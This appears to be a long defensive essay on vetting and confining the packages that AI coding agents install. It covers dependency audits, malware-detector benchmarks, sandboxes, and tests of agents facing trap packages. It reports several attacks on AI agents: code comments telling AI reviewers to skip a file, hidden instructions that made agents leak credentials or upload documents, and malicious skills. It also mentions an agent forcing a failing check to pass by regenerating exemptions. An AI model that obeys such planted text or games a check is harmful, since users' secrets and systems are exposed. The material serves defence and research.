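Large projects work this way. Chromium tells ChromeOS developers to audit the whole crate unless another version already has an audit, in which case they audit only the difference. At Fuchsia, a Google operating system, any trusted developer may certify that a crate is safe to run or deploy, but only specialists may assess its `unsafe` code, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory-safety checks. Legoktm writes in *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, notes from a 2024 conference session, that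 half of Fuchsia is third-party code and that the cryptocurrency project Zcash relies on Fuchsia's reviews.

Sharing audits saves work, but everyone who imports an audit also inherits its mistakes. cargo-vet can't verify that Ana read the code. Its command `cargo vet regenerate exemptions` adds whatever exemptions the check needs to pass, which Mozilla calls the most aggressive solution. An agent told to fix a failing build could run it, just as it could approve every install script at once. cargo-vet also covers only Rust, so the invented calendar server's npm packages would need a similar record of who read which version.

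### What an audit costs

A rough calculation shows why people share audits. Suppose the calendar server brings in 80 packages, the npm average in 2018, and each has about 3,000 lines of code, like the packages on which Guo and colleagues timed their detectors. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, one person would need 480 hours, or three months of full-time work, to read all 240,000 lines. If each package then released one update of 25 lines, the median for npm, reading the 2,000 lines would take four hours. A few very large updates would make the real figure higher.

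Line counts are only a rough guide to review effort. According to Legoktm, one complicated crate for asynchronous tasks took Fuchsia's reviewers longer than crates ten times its size.

People can review code much faster if a program shows them where to look. To check the labels in their malware collection, Guo and colleagues had three experts judge 7,787 packages in about 287 hours of combined work, or just over two minutes per package. The experts read only the code that two scanners had flagged. Such a reading can be enough to confirm obvious malware, but cargo-vet expects far more of an auditor.

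Machine review is cheap by comparison. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a cost per package of $0.023 for PyGuard, a detector for Python packages, and $0.156 for SocketAI, which queries a language model several times. At those prices, scanning 80 packages would cost about $2 with PyGuard or $12 with SocketAI.

AI agents can also search for ordinary bugs. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes 19 agent audits of 16 crates, in which memory errors often showed up as crashes or reports from a testing tool. In a related experiment that repeated the audits, most defects appeared either in many audits or in only one, so a single audit is likely to miss some. A crash is good evidence of a memory bug, but there is no comparable test for malicious intent.

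### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Developers of malware detectors have usually tested them on different data, so the results are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors, in 16 variants, on the 6,420 malicious package versions in their collection and on 7,288 harmless versions from npm's most popular packages.

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of malware that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

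F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are seven of the results:

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with reports of known malware | 98.24% | 93.82% | 95.98% |
| GuardDog | Rules that follow data through the code | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
| SAP (XGBoost variant) | Trained classifier | 94.47% | 83.52% | 88.66% |
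| ProfMal | Classifier trained on graphs of behaviour | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |
| Packj (static mode) | List of sensitive functions | 50.41% | 98.69% | 66.73% |
| GENIE | Strict queries about data flow | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| SocketAI | Language model that challenges its own verdict | 98.21% | 44.41% | 61.16% |

One variant, EMPHunter, has no F1 score because it ranks packages by how unusual their install scripts are.

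Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to the gap between what code can do and what it is meant to do. A program can call the Node.js function `child_process.exec` to run a build step or to give an attacker control of the machine, and the call looks the same. Packj flags packages that use any of 56 sensitive functions. It catches nearly all the malware but also flags more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE flags fewer harmless packages but misses more malware. For example, one of its queries requires at least three kinds of system information to flow into the same web request, so it misses malware that sends only one. GuardDog looks for data that flows from a sensitive source to the network and ignores install hooks known to be legitimate.

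A human reviewer would also consider the package's purpose. A backup tool has to read files and send them somewhere, but a text-colouring library doesn't. IntelGuard similarly uses a language model to assess whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose, after first searching a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 threat reports for similar cases.

SocketAI used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but its detection rate was 49 percentage points lower. Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gap to how the two systems present evidence to the model. That is plausible, but SocketAI differed in several ways. Its second stage instructed the model to question its first verdict, and the model often withdrew a correct detection as a result. SocketAI also read at most 20 files per package. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the threat reports alone.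 The testers had also rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so Socket's commercial scanner may do better.

A tool that analyses only JavaScript files misses the 21% of malicious versions that attack solely through an install script, however good its model or rules. Blocking install scripts stops these attacks, so blocking and code scanning complement each other.

Trained classifiers became much less effective on newer malware. One SAP variant found 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023. Cerebro, another classifier, fell from 77% on malware from 2022 to 27% on malware from 2024 and 2025. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler, with the average number of sensitive function calls per malicious package falling from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. The newer malware resembled ordinary code, and the classifiers had learned to look for features of earlier,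 more complex attacks. IntelGuard found over 91% of the malware in every period from 2021 onwards.

The benchmark may overstate how well the two leading detectors perform. The experts who checked the malware labels used GuardDog to find suspicious code, so malware that it misses may be under-represented. Much of the malware came from public advisories, so IntelGuard may have had access to reports about the same attacks it was tested on. Detectors could perform worse on attacks that nobody has reported yet.

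### Why most alarms can be false

Almost half of the packages in the benchmark are malicious, but malware is much rarer in a registry. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) ran detectors on all 96,287 versions published on npm during one week in 2021 and found 95 malicious ones. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day among 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Both rates are about one in 1,000, not counting malware that the detectors missed.

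Suppose a detector finds 95% of malware and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless packages. These numbers are illustrative. If it scans 100,000 packages and 100 are malicious, it raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share p of malicious packages:

share of alarms that are real = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

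The result depends heavily on p. For the same imaginary detector:

| Malicious packages among those scanned | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, roughly as in the benchmark | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The last row may be closer to the situation of someone who scans only updates to well-known packages.

IntelGuard's results give a similar figure. It raised 108 false alarms on the 7,288 harmless packages, a rate of about 1.5%. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, about 6% of its alarms would be real. The true share might be higher, because popular packages cause more false alarms than ordinary ones. If users accepted an alarm only when IntelGuard and GuardDog agreed, the share of real alarms would rise to about 18%, but the two tools together would find only 86% of the malware.

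People who run detectors on whole registries can accept these odds. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) reports that Cerebro scanned 923,638 new versions from npm and PyPI and flagged 5,976, of which 1,482 (25%) were malicious. Checking the alarms took one person about an hour a day. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms for each real one. In *One Detector Fits All*, a version tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raised two false alarms a day and slightly more real ones. In *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), PyPI's security team confirmed 19 of the 32 packages an automated system had reported. Nobody could count all the malware these deployments missed.

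A company with a limited set of dependencies can use a more sensitive detector. *One Detector Fits All* also monitored 1,596 packages that a large software company used. Even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the security team had to check only 1.24 false alarms a day. An individual who lets an agent install tools has no such team, and will probably start to ignore alarms if almost all of them are false.

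Guo and colleagues suggest running a cheap scanner first and using a language model to check only the packages it flags. The scanner GuardDog takes under three seconds per package, while SocketAI, which uses a language model, takes almost two and a half minutes. The two-step approach saves money and removes some false alarms, but malware that the scanner misses never reaches the model.

### Code that resists reading

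Many npm authors publish minified JavaScript, and many also use a bundler, which combines a program and its dependencies into one file. Obfuscation deliberately disguises what the code does, sometimes to protect a company's trade secrets.

Such files can be too long for language models to analyse. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ai-sdk-ollama, a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads that attackers compromised in June 2026. The attackers encoded the malicious code as a list of 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5-megabyte file, and many scanners skip files of that size. Existing scanners analysed between 69.1% and 85.7% of 512 large files, depending on the scanner and the model.

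*CASHEWS* is a program that prepares such files for a scanner. It decodes disguised text layer by layer, separates the bundled modules, keeps the code that could affect sensitive operations such as sending data, and shortens long names and values. With it, the scanners could analyse at least 98.8% of the files. The share of malware they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points, and the analysis cost about a third less. The program's developers all work at Socket, which sells a scanner of this kind, and they tested it against attackers who didn't yet know about it.

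Some code can't be decoded without information from elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes encrypted code whose key arrives from a server only when the program runs. Attackers have also split an attack across several packages, so that one contains the encrypted data, another decrypts it and a third runs the result. A reviewer who examines each package separately may find nothing wrong.

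Running a suspicious package in a test environment can reveal more, but malware may check what environment it is running in. The fake company packages that Microsoft analysed in May stopped silently if they found signs of an automated build system. They also contained useless code to waste a reviewer's time, and links to invented documentation and bug trackers to look genuine.

Most attackers haven't needed such tricks. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of their malicious versions. They attribute this to npm's failure to scan packages before publication. If more users and registries required a scan, attackers would have more reason to disguise their code, and detectors would probably score lower than they do on the existing collection.

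### Text that targets AI reviewers

A language model that reviews a package may read its comments and documentation as well as its code. An attacker can claim in a comment that a security team has approved the file, and tell automated reviewers to skip it. A person would find this odd, but a model may skip the file.

In the same report, last updated in August 2026, AWS expects attackers to use such text more often and warns that they are "writing malware for AI reviewers to approve". This is a forecast from a company that sells a scanning service, and the report gives no count of packages that contain such text. The danger is still plausible, because attackers already manipulate agents through web pages and emails, and a malicious package can hold as much text as they like.

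A scanner can remove comments before it passes the code to a model, but attackers can also put messages to the model in variable names and strings. Removing comments may also deprive the model of clues to what the code is for. It is better to treat messages that try to influence the review as evidence of possible malice. Honest projects often include instructions for coding agents, but they have little reason to tell a security reviewer to ignore a file.

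The model that reviews the code should also have no credentials and no ability to run commands, so that an attacker who manipulates it can cause a wrong verdict but can't compromise a second machine. A rule-based scanner such as GuardDog adds some protection because it doesn't follow instructions hidden in code comments. This only helps if the user rejects every package that either reviewer flags, which leads to more false alarms.

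### Reviewing differences and refusing unreadable code

Supporters of review say reviewers can reduce the volume of code by reading only what has changed since a version they trust, and can deal with disguised code by refusing anything that nobody can read.

npm can show the difference between two published versions without installing either:

```
npm diff --diff=tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.2 --diff=tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.3
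```

A reviewer who compared the compromised Axios release with the previous one would have seen one meaningful change, the new dependency on plain-crypto-js. With no trusted earlier version of that package to compare against, the reviewer would have needed to read it in full, and its `postinstall` script would have been hard to miss. Reviewers who check only the differences between versions need to read new dependencies too, or they will approve an update whose malicious code is in another package.

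Reviewing updates is particularly important for agents' tools, because a user's approval of one version can carry over to later ones. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Prompt Injection* that, in the seven agent harnesses they tested, a tool could keep its permissions after an update replaced its code.

If a project exempted version 1.0 without reading it, reviewing only the differences between versions won't find malware that was there from the start, however careful the review. The method also works badly on minified files, where one small edit to the source can change names throughout the published file. Attackers can also spread their changes over several updates, although each change then has to look harmless to a reader who sees little else.

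Reviewers can deal with encryption they can't break by refusing unreadable code. Even without knowing what a block of encrypted data contains, they can ask why a calendar tool needs to decrypt and run it. If the tool's author has no convincing answer, the user can choose another tool.

However, harmless software can look just as suspicious. *CASHEWS* describes `@kittycad/lib`, a legitimate package that language models flag as malicious because it contains encoded JavaScript. Kan and colleagues tested a scanner that rejects opaque content. It blocked every update that used code protection, including all 20 legitimate ones.

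A narrower rule, refusing unreadable code only if nobody can trace it to readable source, would cause fewer problems. The same rule is reasonable for native binaries. A minified file would then be acceptable if the author publishes the source and a rebuild gives the same file. The user could also stop when a package changes from readable to unreadable code. Imtiaz and Williams found that about half of the packages that ever contained files missing from their repositories had such files in only some of their updates. Many of these files were probably included by accident, but a new file that is in the package and not in the repository is a good place to start reading.

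## The case for limiting what the tool can reach

Even careful reviewers miss some malicious code. IntelGuard, the strongest detector that Guo and colleagues tested, missed about 6% of the malware, and most users have nothing as good. Agents also install software faster than people can read it. According to Help Net Security, the security company Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, and usually nobody reviews them first.

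Supporters of confinement accept that some malicious code will run, and try to limit the damage. If the calendar server can't open the SSH keys, it matters much less that a reviewer missed the line that tries to steal them. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

The makers of coding agents now hold this view, partly because asking users for permission works badly. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have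 stopped it, because the request came from the user.

### What each layer restrains

Some limits work inside the programming language. NodeSource argues that the runtime, not the package manager, has to restrict what a package can do once a program imports it. Deno, an alternative to Node.js, starts a program with no access to files, the network or environment variables unless the user grants it. Under Deno, the calendar server might start like this:

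```
deno run --allow-env=CALENDAR_TOKEN --allow-net=api.calendar.example \
  npm:tidy-calendar-mcp
```

These permissions apply to the whole process, so a text-colouring package could use the token too. LavaMoat gives each package its own list of the functions and other packages it may use. It can generate the first version of that list from the code, but someone then has to review it, because otherwise a package that was malicious from the start will get access to everything its code uses. Limits of this kind don't restrict compiled components, and the Node.js documentation warns that malicious code can bypass that runtime's own permission mode.

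An operating-system sandbox also restricts compiled code and any programs that the confined program starts. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A malicious program could send SSH keys to an attacker if the network were open, or escape the sandbox if file access were unrestricted, for instance by editing a startup script that later runs outside it.

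The default settings leave gaps. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network and prevents writing outside the project, but it allows reading there, so a command can read the laptop's SSH keys and only the network block stops it from sending them elsewhere. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also blocks the network and restricts writing to the project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Within the project, it makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only so that a command can't plant hooks or settings there. These read-only folders don't include `.vscode`, one of the places where the Miasma worm put a launcher.

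Both companies describe these sandboxes as limits on the commands that the model writes. A harness starts an MCP server from its own configuration, so the same limits may not apply to the server. Anthropic's sandbox is open source and can confine MCP servers that the user starts through it.

A container gives a program its own set of files and processes, so the user only has to identify the few files the tool needs, not every file worth protecting. Stacklok and Docker both offer launchers that run MCP servers in containers. Containers normally share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. In July 2026 an attacker published a malicious release of jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript. The release's install script started a native binary that could load a program into the kernel on Linux, according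 to The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026). Loading a program into the kernel normally requires administrator rights, which an ordinary container withholds.

For stronger separation, Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes on claude.ai. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen to share. The virtual machine takes longer to start and can fail to start.

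Any of these can also use a list of permitted network destinations. A proxy outside the sandbox checks every connection and refuses addresses that aren't on the list. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker. When attackers compromised the TanStack web application libraries in May 2026, their malware sent stolen data to a domain of the messaging service Session because companies were unlikely to block it, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). Few build servers need to reach Session, so a list of permitted addresses would have blocked that connection. But the malware could also upload the data to GitHub with the victim's token, and many build servers need access to GitHub.

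Anthropic's Cowork had the same weakness. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs Anthropic's own service to work. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic now regards each permitted address as a "capability grant", since it gives access to everything the service at that address can do. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users to restrict the kinds of request as well as the domains. For example, if a build server can download from GitHub but not upload to it, malware has one less way to send data out.

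### Installing without secrets, then working without the open internet

Installing a tool requires network access but rarely the user's secrets, while most installed tools need a secret or two and very little network access. Separating the two phases prevents any package code from having both the secrets and open internet access.

For the calendar server, the user can install the packages into an empty folder from a disposable container:

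```
mkdir -p ~/mcp/calendar ~/mcp/calendar-data
docker run --rm --user node -v ~/mcp/calendar:/app -w /app node:24 \
  npm install --save-exact tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.2
```

If a dependency has a malicious install script, the script runs in a container with no calendar token, SSH keys or cloud credentials. It can still use the network, but Docker stops its processes and deletes the container when npm finishes. The harness then starts the server in a second container:

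```
"calendar": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i", "--user", "node", "--read-only",
           "--network", "calendar-only",
           "-e", "CALENDAR_TOKEN",
           "-v", "/home/ana/mcp/calendar:/app:ro",
           "-v", "/home/ana/mcp/calendar-data:/data",
           "node:24", "node",
           "/app/node_modules/tidy-calendar-mcp/index.js"],
  "env": { "CALENDAR_TOKEN": "..." }
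}
```

The server can read its own code, write to one folder for its database, and use one token. `calendar-only` stands for a Docker network whose only way out is a proxy that forwards requests to the calendar service. The most laborious part for the user is setting up that proxy and giving the server its address. A server that ignores the proxy can't connect.

If the server turned out to be malicious, the damage would depend on the setup:

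| How the server runs | Can it read the SSH keys? | Can it contact an attacker's machine? | Can it misuse the calendar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through npx, without limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a sandbox that allows reading, with only the calendar service permitted | Yes | No | Yes |
| In a container with an open network | No | Yes | Yes |
| In a container with the proxy | No | No | Yes |

A malicious server could send out stolen text through the calendar itself by pasting it into an appointment and inviting the attacker as a guest. The calendar service would then deliver it. The text could be an SSH key if the server runs in the sandbox that allows reading, but in the container with the proxy, the server has little to send except appointments and the calendar token. It can still put instructions to the agent in its replies.

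In Codex's cloud version, the setup phase has internet access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the internet before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from an agent that an attacker has manipulated, but not from a malicious install script, which runs during setup.

Some projects can't install everything without a secret. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user needs a GitHub token during setup because the project depends on private repositories. With npm, the user can separate the download from the code that uses it:

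```
npm ci --ignore-scripts   # network and a read-only token, no install scripts
npm rebuild               # install scripts, no network and no token
```

This only helps if the two commands run in separate containers. Packages whose scripts download a compiled program will fail at the second step, and the user can decide what to do about each one.

### The Tensorlake compromise

Tensorlake sells a cloud platform that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Its software kit for JavaScript and TypeScript is downloaded from npm about 12,000 times a week. On 7 October 2026 someone pushed malicious files to the kit's repository under a maintainer's name, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). A day later the project's own release workflow published them in version 0.5.144.

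The kit runs outside the isolated environments because developers use it to send work into them. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that people install it directly on workstations, application servers and build servers. A `preinstall` hook started a worm on these machines before anyone had imported the kit. The worm looked for SSH keys, for npm, GitHub and cloud credentials, and for the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools, which often hold MCP server credentials. The attackers didn't need to breach Tensorlake's sandbox, and the law firm says they didn't.

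Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. npm 12's default settings or a one-day waiting period would have stopped it, so the case doesn't support relying on confinement alone. But if a user had allowed the script to run, installing the package in a container without secrets would have left the worm little to steal.

The container would have needed access to very few files, though. The worm wrote settings files into every repository it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. If a developer had given the installation container the whole project folder, the worm could have planted these files there and later run on the laptop. A safer method is to copy only `package.json` and the lockfile into the container, then copy the installed packages out.

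The worm could also monitor a stolen GitHub token and run destructive code if the owner revoked it. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to remove the monitor before revoking the token. A monitor that started in a disposable container would have stopped when the installation ended.

### A useful tool needs a credential worth stealing

Confinement keeps the calendar server from reading the SSH keys, but the server still needs access to the calendar to do its job. Likewise, a mail tool needs access to the user's mail, and a deployment tool needs access to the company's servers. Critics can fairly say that confinement helps least with the most dangerous tools.

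The user can at least give the tool a credential with less access. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials from 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), 10,431 of these requests went to repositories that the account's owner could write to but didn't own. If each stolen token had covered only one repository, the attacker would have reached far fewer.

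A credential can also expire quickly. After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced many of its GitHub tokens but missed one. The attackers used it to enter the company's repositories and later demanded a ransom. If that token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to them even though the company forgot to replace it.

Limiting what a token can do matters more than making it expire quickly, because expiry doesn't stop code that runs while the token is valid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that malicious code in the TanStack attack took a short-lived token from the memory of a running build, and that the attackers published 84 malicious versions within six minutes. An attacker can also use a short-lived credential with broad powers to create lasting ones. The script in the November campaign created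 long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud and made changes to cloud accounts that remained after the victims had replaced every token.

A third option is to keep the credential out of the tool's environment. OpenAI recommends a broker, a program outside the environment that adds the secret to approved requests. Anthropic does this for Git in the web version of Claude Code, where the sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the right branch, then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

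The proxy could attach the calendar token to the calendar server's requests. A malicious server could then misuse the calendar while it was running, but it couldn't give the token to an attacker to use later. The proxy could also refuse requests that invite guests from outside the company, though some users want that feature. This is probably the best available answer to the objection, but few people will build such a proxy for one tool.

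### The sandbox is also software

The Tensorlake attack is a reason to distrust the software that provides isolation. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox relies on bubblewrap, socat (a network relay) and ripgrep (a search tool). Anthropic's setup instructions also offer an optional filter, which users install from npm. If an attacker compromised that package, its code could run with the user's full access while the user was setting up the sandbox.

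Still, a user installs a sandbox once and may run hundreds of tools in it, so it deserves extra care. The Linux distribution supplies bubblewrap and socat, and the user can pin the filter's version and wait a week before updating it. A few widely used components are also easier to examine than every package an agent might install.

Anthropic's experience suggests that older components are more dependable. It reports that gVisor and the virtual-machine software have been reliable, while its own proxy failed. It also had to fix three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A sandbox can't help if the harness runs the attacker's code before applying the sandbox. By this standard, a new tool such as AWS's Strands Box calls for caution. This open-source sandbox uses an agent's earlier actions to decide whether to allow the next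 one, and it was still a developer preview in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

Outsiders often can't judge a sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who praised Anthropic's account, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them.

### When the limits get in the way

People will soon turn off a limit that blocks legitimate work. Codex has a flag that turns off its sandbox and approval prompts, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. There is sometimes a good reason to use it. Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, and OpenAI then suggests turning it off and relying on the container. But OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

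Supporters reply that a well-placed limit causes fewer interruptions than the prompts it replaces. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The figure measures convenience rather than safety, and Anthropic hasn't published the data behind it. Still, a user who sees about a sixth as many prompts is more likely to read them. For people who can't judge a shell command, Anthropic recommends that administrators set limits the user can't override.

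Anthropic has relaxed its own limits too. Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, which made them harder to audit, and updates to the virtual machine broke their dependencies. Some servers couldn't run there at all because they had to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic moved local servers out and now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, with administrators deciding which ones to allow. The calendar server would therefore run on the laptop with the user's access unless the user put it in a container, while the agent's own code would run in a virtual machine.

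## Whether agents notice what they install

The five approaches leave open who should check a package when an agent decides to install it. The model could do it, since it already reads the project's files and can identify most popular packages by name. Claude Code and Codex already have optional modes in which a classifier decides which commands can run without the user's approval, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026). Alternatively, a small program in the harness could apply the same fixed rules to every installation, whichever model issues the command.

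### Twelve traps in project files

Bagmar and Saraf tested how well models do this when the prompt gives no hint about security. They built small Python projects that each contained one trap, such as a misspelled package name in the README. They asked an agent to read each project's files, install all the dependencies, and import the main module to confirm that the setup worked.

The June 2026 tests covered twelve scenarios and nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, ran Opus and Sonnet. Codex ran three OpenAI models, and Cursor chose a model automatically. In five of the scenarios, each pairing had 30 runs, three on each of ten packages. In the other seven, each pairing had ten runs on a single project.

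A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided the trap or warned the user before installing anything. A warning after installation counted as a failure, because a malicious package could already have run its code. This rule greatly affects the results. In four of the scenarios about names, agents issued the command to install the wrong package in 91 runs and noticed the problem afterwards in 68 of them.

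These results are totals over all nine pairings. The untrusted registry has two rows because Bagmar and Saraf tested it both on the user's own machine and on the internet.

| Class | Trap | Runs caught | Worst and best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 29 and 30 of 30 |
| Name | Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 | 2 and 30 of 30 |
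| Name | Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Name | Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 | 13 and 30 of 30 |
| Name | README and manifest disagree | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Name | 377 misspellings in one file | 44 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Source | Private registry that also offers a fake version of a public package | 55 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Source | Untrusted registry on the user's machine | 17 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
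| Source | Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Source | Registry address hidden in the requirements file | 25 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Version | Pinned version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |
| Configuration | Build file that redirects pip to another registry | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Program output | Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |

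Agents caught most misspelled package names but missed most untrusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that this reflects the models' training data. Security advisories often list misspelled packages, whereas an extra registry is a routine setting. For example, the machine-learning library PyTorch has its own package index, whose address appears in over 10,000 public requirements files. Every pairing also refused to install a package that an error message recommended, but most followed similar directions in the project's own files.

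Results varied widely between pairings, which the totals don't show. Cursor installed the plausible variant in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus never did. A more expensive model wasn't always safer, since Sonnet installed that variant more often than Haiku in Claude Code. The best evidence for relying on the model is Opus in Claude Code, which caught every trap in every run, apart from the vulnerable versions.

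No pairing refused to install a vulnerable version in these runs. The user had asked the agent to install the project's dependencies, and the project pinned those versions. Many developers would want the agent to install them and then report the problem. A warning after installation is still useful because a vulnerable package does no harm until someone exploits the flaw. Opus gave such a warning in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and in 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings never did.

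### The same model in another harness

For the untrusted registry on the user's machine, Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus identical files and changed only the harness. Opus caught the trap in 10 of 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. If the harness made no difference, the 19 successes would be spread at random over the 40 runs. The chance that all ten Claude Code runs would be among them is:

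C(19, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.0001

The order of the two harnesses reversed when the registry was on the internet and the model was Sonnet, which caught it in 0 of 10 runs with Claude Code and 10 of 10 with Copilot CLI. The order reversed again for the build file that redirects pip, which Sonnet caught in every Claude Code run and no Copilot CLI run. So neither harness is safer in general.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs. They attribute Copilot CLI's success with the internet registry to security instructions in its system prompt, the standing text that a harness gives the model. Both explanations are plausible, but the harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and approval rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of these. No one was present to review Claude Code's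 commands, and Sonnet missed the local registry in 7 of 10 runs despite the same pause.

Whether the local registry counts as a trap is also debatable, because developers often run a registry on their own machines for testing. Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of their analysis of security prompts for that reason. The internet registry is more clearly a trap, and changing the harness changed the result from no detections to detection every time. A model that catches a trap in one harness may miss it in another, or even in the next version of the same harness.

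### Knowledge that models don't use

Models often miss problems that they can explain when asked. Bagmar and Saraf tested whether instructions help by adding increasingly specific warnings about package names and sources to the prompt for three Codex models. The models' detection rate for the hidden registry rose from 0% to 33%, then 87%, then 93%. They never detected a vulnerable version, although one agent called it "quite old".

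Telling Sonnet to check each version against published vulnerabilities raised its refusals for one package from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. Together, the two tests suggest that a warning helps only with the kind of problem it names. However, the tests used different models, with 15 runs per prompt in one and 10 in the other, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from the untrusted local registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, Sonnet found the problem every time. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it during setup. The review was also an easier task, because the user's question ended with "Anything look off?" and the package's files were already on disk. The test doesn't show how often the same question would produce false alarms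 in clean projects.

A package manager's warning can prompt an agent to tell the user about a vulnerability, but agents don't always pass it on. Bagmar and Saraf asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of PyPI, npm and Rust's registry. pip and Cargo print no warnings about known vulnerabilities, and neither model mentioned any when using them. npm prints an audit after installation. Opus passed the warning on to the user in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

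### Harmful content in trusted material

An agent may refuse an openly malicious instruction but carry out the same action as part of its work. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairings of harness and model on 1,070 malicious agent skills. The agents wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the pairing. Explicit instructions to do harm never succeeded in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

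These figures are not directly comparable, because the first range includes code that the agent wrote but never ran. In Claude Code with Sonnet, the agent ran the harmful code in 2.3% of cases, which is the rate to compare with 0%. The harness also affected how often harmful code ran. The model GLM-4.7 ran it in 2.4% of cases in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which relies on the model itself to avoid running harmful code.

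In October 2026, the security company Forever Security found that instructions planted on a user's computer could lead coding agents to install a malicious package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

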